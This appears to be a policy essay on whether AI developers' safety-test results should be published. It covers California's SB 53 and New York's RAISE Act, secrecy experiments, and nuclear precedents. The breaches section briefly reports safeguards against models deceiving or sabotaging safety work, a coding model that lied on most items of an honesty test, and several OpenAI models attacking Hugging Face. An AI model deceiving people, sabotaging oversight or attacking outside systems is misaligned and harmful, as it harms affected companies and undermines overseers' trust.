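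New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act much closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final act omits the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

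### What developers must now publish

Both states impose their most extensive duties on developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| For the public | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Largely the same |
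| For the state | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in certain ways. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Smaller frontier developers in California have to publish a basic report on each model, but not their risk assessments.

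Of the information SB 53 covers, the summaries about internal use come closest to being an official secret. Developers give them to the state, but the public learns nothing from them, even though a developer's strongest model may be one that only its own staff can use. New York's law created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes. It also requires developers to disclose their ownership, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists among the differences from California's law.

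SB 53 would have ruled out some of the earlier excuses for releasing models without safety reports. It defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, so a developer can't claim an exemption because a better model exists. Calling a release experimental might still work occasionally, because the law doesn't count it as deployment when a developer gives outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. It would be hard to claim that purpose for a model offered to hundreds of millions of people.

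### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, and rated its hacking abilities "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

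In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher notes that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure that kind of independence. Two outside analysts cited in the article found the wording perfectly clear. In this case OpenAI had published its report on time, and critics used it to make their accusation.

Google's update to Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems, more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on one test of abstract reasoning. Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests applied. It later said that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and the Midas Project suspects that the update was already using the new model. If so, Google probably should have published a report when the update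 launched.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, announced Grok 4.5 as its smartest model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The next day, the newsletter article *Model Drop* found no safety report. The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken the law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The company knew how to write such a report, since its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had covered biological, chemical and cyber risks in April. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* came out later and said its primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities to show where the model is most useful.

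California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and none of these accusations appears to have led to a penalty so far. A fine might not hurt much. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion value, which is like fining someone with $730,000 one dollar. Bad publicity and repeated violations could cost a company more.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy, but just before the law took effect it published a separate, thinner framework to comply with it. Gallagher complains that only the vague promises are therefore binding. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

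In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to KQED, the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions but did not have to be reported under California's law, SB 53. The law generally treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The next month, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The new rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request could be useful even if OpenAI made it partly out of self-interest.

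### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal state laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws. According to Gallagher, the proposal included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, so Americans could lose their legal right to these reports with no federal replacement.

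Companies may also sue. xAI has challenged another California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI considers the law an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets and a form of forced speech. A developer could make the same arguments against a duty to publish test results, but on trade secrets it would have to overcome the Supreme Court's pesticide ruling against Monsanto.

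### A falling transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

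Part of the fall comes from a change in the criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original criteria, and it also added new companies. Most of the index has little to do with dangerous abilities, so a developer could publish excellent safety reports and still score badly. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. The edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

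### How much the missing reports had to do with the laws

SB 53 requires a safety report by the time of release, as critics of Google and xAI had wanted. Bankston had said in April 2025 that if developers kept breaking their promises, lawmakers would have to impose requirements "that the companies can’t shirk". These facts do not by themselves show that the missing reports led to the law.

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that missing safety reports prompted this legislation. Wiener introduced SB 1047 before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and legislators introduced the RAISE Act in early March 2025, before the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Wiener announced the transparency rules in SB 53 on July 9, 2025, the same day xAI released Grok 4, so criticism of that model's missing report could not have prompted them. He credited the governor's experts for the rules.

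Newsom's veto probably shaped SB 53 more than any missing report did. Wiener learned from it that Newsom would not sign a bill with heavy duties, and disclosure was the obvious thing left to ask for. Most big developers already published some safety reports, so the new duty added little to their work, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The states also had another reason to act because Congress had not passed a law of its own.

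The missing reports may have helped the bills pass. A company can argue that a law is unnecessary because developers already publish safety reports voluntarily, and that argument became much harder to make after xAI released Grok 4 without one. But no legislator seems to have said that a particular missing report changed their vote.

The evidence that the law made companies publish is somewhat better. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 31, the day before SB 53 took effect, although xAI had voluntarily published an earlier version in August. The earlier version barred xAI from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test, but a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, had spotted the violation.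 AI Lab Watch could do so only because xAI had published both the limit and the score. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

Britain had the most formal protest, a letter from parliamentarians, but passed no law. In 2024 Peter Kyle, who later became technology minister, had promised to require leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach, and the letter did not revive them.

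## How disclosure and secrecy change what the public believes and does

Each position on disclosing risk findings depends on a guess about how people will react. Defenders of secrecy guess that citizens will accept an official's word that a model is dangerous. Supporters of publication guess that people will use the findings, or that companies will behave better because people might use them. Those who want public rules and independent overseers guess that citizens will trust secret findings more if an outsider has checked them. Researchers have tested versions of these guesses, but mostly on subjects such as foreign policy, plane crashes and restaurant kitchens.

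### Secrecy as a sign of quality

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, 97 people recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support certain foreign politicians. Everyone read one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. The researchers told some people that the bad fact was secret and the good one public, and told the others the reverse. Labeling the bad fact secret, instead of the good one, lowered average support from 3.01 to 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research.

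In another experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft. Students who thought the National Security Council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11, while those who thought it had always been public gave it 6.89. In the third experiment, people also thought better of a decision if it was based on secret information. Travers argues that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality because quality is hard to judge.

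The samples were small, and the participants could read the secret facts, unlike a citizen who hears that a classified test found a model dangerous. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) is closer to that citizen's situation. It describes two survey experiments on military action and argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise public support, because people infer that the policy is working.

People could therefore trust officials who cite secret findings more than the evidence warrants. Some listeners may have believed David Sacks's alarming account of the Fable 5 jailbreak more readily because the government's evidence was secret. Overseers could make the same mistake. A senator might trust a classified score over a better-designed test that AISI has published. Some legislators do avoid this mistake, as Sara Jacobs did after the TikTok briefing.

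### Secrecy as a sign of guilt

Secrecy can also make people suspicious. *Classified or Coverup* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed the fuel tank, but some people believe the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government hid it.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,524 people recruited online to three groups. One group read three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so they looked censored although nothing was missing. The control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated how likely various explanations were.

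| Group | Share who leaned towards the conspiracy theory |
|---|---|
| Recipes | 26% |
| Documents without black boxes | 18% |
| Documents with black boxes | 24% |

The redactions raised the average belief in a conspiracy by only 0.15 standard deviations, but that was enough to cancel most of the reduction the documents had produced. In a second experiment, the researchers told readers that the government had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security. The censored documents still left people more suspicious than the complete ones did, but this time both versions left people less suspicious than the recipes did.

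The experiments suggest that a safety report with explained redactions, which SB 53 allows, would reassure people less than a complete report, but probably at least as much as no report. The experiments can't show how people react when officials refuse to release anything, as happened with the 30 records in October, because nobody told the control group that the government was withholding documents.

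A popular argument for disclosure is that withholding a result looks worse than disclosing a bad one. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reported a similar effect for personal secrets, but a 2024 attempt to replicate it failed, so the paper is weak support for the argument.

People may respect a secret that seems to protect the country and distrust one that seems to protect officials. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* supports this with an experiment in which people generally disliked secret talks between governments, but were more willing to accept them if the talks involved sensitive information or were more likely to succeed in private. They were less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The public could therefore be much more willing to accept the reported pause in CAISI's publications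 if the reason was fear of helping attackers rather than a quarrel between government offices.

The loss of confidence may also extend beyond the officials responsible. In survey experiments reported in *Documents and democracy* (2025), people generally tolerated government secrecy, but reading that the White House had mishandled classified documents lowered their confidence in democracy as a whole. This is only indirect evidence about suppressed test results, because being careless with secrets is different from withholding too much.

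### Whether openness raises trust

Experiments give little support for the idea that openness builds trust, even if secrecy can breed suspicion. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, tested 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. Some visited a website about a government policy, which dealt with local air pollution in the Netherlands and identity theft in South Korea, while a control group saw no website. The students then rated the government body's competence, honesty and concern for citizens on five-point scales.

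Korean students who read a full account of how officials had reached a decision rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower than the control group did. Those who read a balanced account of the policy rated it about 0.4 points lower, and those who read about poor results rated it 1.06 points lower. The Dutch students hardly reacted. Openness did not make either group think the government significantly more honest, although supporters of openness would expect that effect most.

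The researchers suggest that Koreans accept larger differences in power and expect more of those who govern them. But students in the two countries also read about different policies and levels of government, and the Korean groups were small, so culture may not explain the gap.

Other studies support this. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Transparency of public decision-making* (2010), an earlier Dutch experiment, found that people who saw more of a local council's minutes became more negative about the council. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht warned in 2011 that open decision making could make decisions seem less legitimate. She later found that openness helped less when officials had to weigh human lives against other goods than in areas such as leisure. Decisions about dangerous AI models clearly involve weighing lives in this way.

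Public rules may not reassure people much either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin made some people aware of their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. Their trust in federal agencies stayed the same or fell slightly. Supporters of second-order publicity can't assume that knowing a secret review has good rules will lead citizens to trust it.

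Trust in government is valuable only when the government deserves it, so these results are not a strong argument for secrecy. If a testing centre publishes scores showing that its tests are poor, citizens should think less of the centre. An experiment that measures only trust in a regulator can't be used to judge whether the regulator's decisions deserve acceptance. The studies do show that officials who publish in the hope of becoming popular will probably be disappointed, and may stop publishing.

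### What restaurant grades did

Supporters of disclosure often care more about its effect on behaviour than on trust. Their favourite example used to be restaurant hygiene. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade of A, B or C to display. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%.

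The basic method behind the 20% figure compares two changes:

Effect of grading = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

The subtraction removes statewide influences, such as a hot summer. It works only if admissions in both places would have followed the same trend without the grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that they would not have. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, but longer records showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had peaked in the south of the state in 1994. Illness there was therefore already falling when the grades were introduced.

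The researchers then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) includes a version of this test in which the estimates amount to a fall of about 27% both in Los Angeles and in the counties without new grades.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They still found a clear drop compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho thought this unlikely because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the main source of the outbreak seems to have been one large egg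 ranch, which later pasteurised its eggs. Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is stronger, but nobody in the exchange overturned the findings that scores rose and customers noticed.

Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 paper on Los Angeles, and people cited the drop in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil also relied on the Los Angeles result in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which argues that disclosure works when people get simple information as they make a decision, and when companies notice and respond to the change in their customers' behaviour.

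Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known sceptics of mandatory disclosure, call it a "spectacular failure". They argue that people face far too many disclosures, rarely read them and often can't use what they do read. They once treated Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades as a success, according to Ho and colleagues, though they later doubted the size of the effect.

Simple information sometimes changes behaviour. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a study with the review site Yelp in San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants, and a prominent warning cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that got a warning were also less likely to get another. The scores meet the conditions in *Full Disclosure* almost perfectly, because diners see them while choosing where to eat and can easily go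 somewhere else.

A safety report on a frontier model meets hardly any of these conditions, because it is long and few users would choose a chatbot based on its virology score. The conditions fit professional readers better. For example, a hospital's security team might repair its network sooner if it learned that a model on sale to the public could take over a company's computers.

A simple grade for AI models could also go wrong. *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places, found that grading had serious faults in practice. Inspectors in San Diego gave inflated grades, and those in New York scored inconsistently, according to Transparency Policy, a website on disclosure rules. AI developers mostly grade themselves, so they have more reason to be generous than restaurant inspectors do. Ho and colleagues also cite a study in which report cards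 on heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected their patients. A developer could similarly choose tests that make its model look safe.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults. In the poll, 89% supported making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before release, so most people evidently see no conflict between publication and oversight. Only 9% thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to protect the public.

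Verasight's 89% figure shows that disclosure is popular in general, but people might still oppose publishing a particular result if experts said it might help a criminal. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and usually paired each policy with the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred required safeguards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%, and preferred even a temporary ban to no rules. A question about disclosure that included the strongest objection would be more informative than Verasight's figure.

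Americans have much less faith in the people who hold the findings. In January 2026 Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, asked how much people "trust the Trump Administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". The answers were:

- a great deal: 15%
- a fair amount: 21%
- not a lot: 16%
- not at all: 39%
- not sure: 9%

In the group's list of questions, this one comes right after two about whether the administration is too close to "Big Tech" and who benefits from the president's AI policies. If people answered in that order, the earlier questions may have lowered their trust.

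Other polls, however, also found doubt that the government will handle AI well. CBS News found that most Americans did not expect government policy to ensure that people use AI appropriately, though Republicans were divided. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC found little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Yet eight in ten respondents to the same poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

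The Intelligence Studies Project's *2023-2024 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (2025) found that most Americans considered the intelligence agencies vital and effective, but that partisanship strongly influenced their views. An assurance from the NSA about a classified test may therefore persuade the president's supporters and few others, which is a practical reason to have overseers from both parties.

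None of these polls measures how people react to an actual risk finding. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked its main AI questions in February and March and again in June and July, before and after the government took Fable 5 off the market. Even if opinions changed, the survey couldn't separate the effect of the secrecy from the effects of other events that spring.

### An experiment on secret AI findings

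None of the experiments above involved secret findings about AI, but an experiment that did would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could tell 3,500 American adults that the government has withdrawn Larch, the invented model, because of a hacking test. They would assign participants at random to five groups of 700 and afterwards tell everyone that Larch does not exist.

| Group | What people read about the test |
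|---|---|
| Secret | Officials say that a classified test found Larch dangerous |
| Secret, overseer agrees | An independent expert has seen the results and supports the withdrawal |
| Secret, overseer disagrees | The expert says that rival models did just as well |
| Published, strong evidence | Larch succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and no rival in more than one |
| Published, weak evidence | Larch succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, and so did its rivals |

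All participants then say whether the withdrawal was right. The researchers could also ask them "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?", which YouGov asked Americans in November (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, 2026), and a matching question about government officials.

If support for the withdrawal is much higher among people shown strong published evidence than among those shown weak evidence, ordinary readers can use test results. If the expert's opinion makes as much difference, an overseer can partly substitute for publication. If people told only about a classified test are as supportive as those who saw strong evidence, they are trusting officials whether or not the test justifies that trust. The researchers could then tell half of that group that the evidence was weak and measure how far their trust falls.

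The groups need to be fairly large because the effects may be small. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the size Nyhan and colleagues found, requires about 700 people per group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15²).

A second experiment, set in hospitals, could measure what people do with a finding, which a survey can't. Researchers would send a short summary of several models' hacking scores to the security teams of randomly chosen hospitals and a general warning about AI to the others, then compare how quickly the two groups repaired known flaws over the next three months. If the scores made no difference, supporters of publication would need to present them in a more useful form or rely on other readers to act on them.

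## How secrecy about nuclear weapons and reactors compares

Experiments and polls show how people react to a secret over minutes or months. The history of nuclear technology covers decades, and some of the US government's secrets about it concerned dangers to the public.

### Why AI might be different

People who think secrecy does more harm in AI usually note that states buy weapons, while private companies sell AI to the public. They see a secret AI test as closer to a secret drug trial than to a secret missile test. In August 2026, Reed Albergotti pointed out in Semafor that the United States has no secret methods for approving medicines. He also suspected that the government did not yet have much of a testing method to hide.

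Some writers on security do not see AI as an ordinary product. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks argues that AI companies are already strategic sites targeted by rival intelligence services, and that the state should enforce secrecy about assets such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But it also calls for mandatory transparency and safety evaluations for models of intermediate risk. Someone can therefore support military-level security at an AI company and still want it to publish its risk findings.

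A stronger reply to the claim that AI is different is that nuclear technology also put the public at risk. The public didn't buy atomic bombs, but American bomb tests dropped radioactive dust on almost every county in the country. Private companies sold nuclear electricity to millions of households, and an accident could have killed people who bought none of it. The government knew more about both dangers than it told the public, and that undisclosed knowledge is the nearest nuclear equivalent of a secret AI test result.

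### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a category of secrets called restricted data. The 1954 version of the act, which is still in force, applies the term to all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
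- the use of that material to produce energy

Data leave the category only when the government declassifies them.

Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data are secret from the moment they exist, whoever creates them. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information, and whose work the government then classified. Sharing restricted data is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so.

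In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on interviews and public sources. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar material. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

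The government ordinarily can't classify a risk finding that an AI company makes on its own, because normal classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear findings may be an exception. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could well be restricted data, even if the model pieced them together from public sources. If so, a developer might commit a crime by publishing its model's answers about warheads, although it could publish the model's answers about viruses.

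Because the definition includes energy, the knowledge needed to build a power station also started out secret. The 1954 act let private companies own and run reactors under licence, and in the mid-1950s the commission declassified most of the information they needed. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they considered releasing some information from the wartime bomb project.

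The commission made bombs, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, so the officials who decided whether to publish a frightening estimate worked for the agency it would embarrass.

### Fallout, film and milk

From 1951 the commission tested bombs above ground in Nevada. The explosions released radioactive iodine-131, which fell on pastures. Cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk. In people, iodine collects in the thyroid, where the radiation can cause cancer. Children were in the most danger because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids.

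Film manufacturers learned about fallout early because radiation spoils film. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* describes how a Kodak scientist traced spots on film to contaminated cardboard packaging, and traced the contamination to a nuclear explosion. The explosion was the world's first, in New Mexico, more than 1,000 miles from the Indiana mill that supplied the cardboard.

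After the first Nevada test, in January 1951, snow fell on Kodak's headquarters in Rochester, New York, and Geiger counters there showed 25 times the normal radiation. Kodak threatened to sue. The Atomic Energy Commission then agreed to tell the company about future tests and where the fallout would probably land, according to *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997). It gave maps and forecasts to the rest of the photographic industry too. Companies could then wait a few months before using materials that might be contaminated, a member of the industry's trade association explains in the Las Vegas Sun article *Study's slow release may mean more thyroid cases*.

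Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so about 3% is left after 40 days and 0.1% after 80. With a warning no more detailed than the one Kodak got, dairies could have turned contaminated milk into cheese or powder and stored it until the radioactivity fell, and parents could have given small children tinned milk for a few weeks after each test.

The commission may not have understood the danger in milk when the tests began. But in 1953 researchers at Hanford, one of its own sites, found radioactive iodine in the milk of sheep that had eaten it, and in 1955 British scientists told a United Nations conference that infants were especially vulnerable. Most of the iodine came from tests in 1952, 1953, 1955 and 1957, so a warning in 1955 would still have been in time for roughly half of those years.

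A government can act on a nuclear risk without disclosing everything it knows about it. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in October 1957, British officials made farmers throw away the milk from about 200 square miles, but they kept the full report on the accident secret for 30 years.

American officials made some information public. The commission mentioned its help to film manufacturers in a public report in 1957, and Congress held hearings on fallout. But Ortmeyer and Makhijani, who worked for a group critical of the nuclear weapons establishment, point out that testimony to Congress in 1959 put thyroid doses at 0.2 to 0.4 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later estimates put the average dose to children at 6 to 14 rad. The commission also tried to suppress a 1962 report of much higher doses to children in St. George, Utah.

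In 1982 Congress ordered a national study of fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests, and the National Cancer Institute released it in 1997. The U.S. Senate's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998) records a hearing at which the institute's director, Richard Klausner, summarised the findings. About 160 million Americans had received an average of 2 rad, and children who drank a lot of milk in the worst-affected areas may have received 100 rad or more.

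The institute first estimated that the tests would cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers over people's lifetimes. It then widened the range to between 11,300 and 212,000, with a central estimate of 49,000. Klausner put the usual fatality rate for thyroid cancer at 5% to 10%. At that rate, 49,000 cancers would cause about 2,500 to 4,900 deaths.

These figures are very uncertain. The institute had few measurements from the 1950s and could not find higher cancer rates in the places with more fallout. According to Cancer Network, Klausner said that the children of that period would have developed about 500,000 thyroid cancers anyway, which makes the extra ones hard to detect.

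The tests caused these cancers, and secrecy contributed only to those that a warning would have prevented. Nobody seems to have estimated that share, but it could be large, because most of the iodine reached people through milk, which they could have avoided if warned.

The institute's own delay probably did less harm to health. It had preliminary results several years before 1997, and Klausner admitted that it should have told the public faster. But a panel of experts later advised against screening the population because it found no evidence that screening would help people live longer, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer*.

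The damage to trust was easier to see. Senator Tom Harkin grew up drinking local milk in a heavily contaminated part of Iowa, and his family had thyroid problems. He complained that the government had "protected rolls of film, but not the lives of our kids".

People living downwind of the tests also sued. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn them, but an appeals court reversed the decision because the law protected the government from such claims. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, in which it apologised and offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived in listed counties of Utah, Nevada and Arizona.

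Congress drew up that list seven years before the national dose estimates came out. The estimates showed that four of the five most exposed counties were in Idaho, which the law had left out. By the time Congress added Idaho in 2025, many of the people who had drunk the milk had died. Congress also revived the lapsed programme that year and raised the payment to $100,000.

### Two estimates of a reactor disaster

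In 1957 Congress was preparing to limit what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The commission answered with WASH-740, officially Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, and published it. An update in 1965 was much more alarming. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the worst case in each:

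| | 1957 study | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Year of release | 1957 | 1973 |

The 1957 study described an accident in which the cooling and containment systems all failed. The experts the commission consulted put the chance of this at about one in a million per reactor per year, though according to the study nobody would ever know the exact figure. Later that year Congress limited total compensation for an accident to $560 million. Anyone could work out that this was 8% of the study's estimate of the worst-case damage.

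The update's results were worse mainly because newer reactors were larger. Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the commission hoped to soften the results by adding probabilities. One estimate was that a reactor would have at most one major accident in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another was so optimistic that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The commission's staff considered both estimates useless.

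According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by today's nuclear regulator, the commission decided not to publish the update because it was flawed and would look bad. The commission told the Joint Committee that the estimated consequences had grown, but it refused to give the update to antinuclear campaigners or, in 1970, to Senator Mike Gravel. Wellock, the regulator's historian, writes that the update "was not secret". It was apparently unclassified and unpublished, like the White House's AI framework when officials finished it in August 2026.

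Accounts differ on who forced the report's release. Wellock credits Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, who threatened to sue. The campaign group WISE International credits a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists. In both accounts, the people who got the report already knew it existed. Kodak had also obtained its warnings by threatening to sue, but families drinking contaminated milk did not know they had grounds to sue.

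The commission reasonably worried that readers might think a disaster was likely, because the update described an extreme accident without a believable probability. But the 1957 study had the same weakness, and the commission had published it with an explanation. By withholding the update, the commission left the public with figures it knew were out of date. Congress extended the limit on compensation in 1965, and power companies ordered well over 100 reactors before the update came out. Towns near the proposed sites had to debate the reactors using the 1957 figures.

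No known illness or death resulted from withholding the update. The harm to safety regulation is harder to judge. Pressure from Gravel and others led the commission to start a much better study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. Some officials mostly wanted reassurance from it. Wellock quotes a quip by the commissioner James Ramey: "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

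Rasmussen's August 1974 draft found that most accidents would do less damage than people feared but that serious accidents were much more likely. It estimated the chance of a serious accident at one in 17,000 a year for each reactor. With 100 reactors, that means one about every 170 years, compared with one every 10,000 years if the chance were one in a million. Much of the risk came from small leaks and human error, but regulators had paid more attention to large pipe breaks.

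If the commission had published its update in 1965, the same pressure might have produced this knowledge years earlier, though this is speculative because the methods were still immature. Publication alone was also not enough. A small leak and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, almost five years after the draft came out, and regulators applied many of the draft's lessons only after the accident.

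Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because promoting nuclear power conflicted with regulating it, and gave regulation to a separate agency. The withheld update was only one of several complaints against the commission. Congress also passed a bill that year to give nuclear information to its other committees and members, and the commission did not object.

### AI, bombs and reactors side by side

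| | Frontier AI models | Nuclear bombs | Power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | More than a billion people | Nine governments | Electricity customers in about 30 countries |
| Non-users exposed | Potentially everyone | Potentially everyone in a war; about 160 million Americans in the Nevada tests | People downwind of an accident, sometimes in other countries |
| Who developed it | Mostly private companies | Governments and their contractors | Governments, then private companies |
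| Who profits | Developers and their investors | Contractors | Manufacturers and power companies |
| Can people refuse it? | Users often can; non-users can't | No | Rarely, though residents can oppose a licence |
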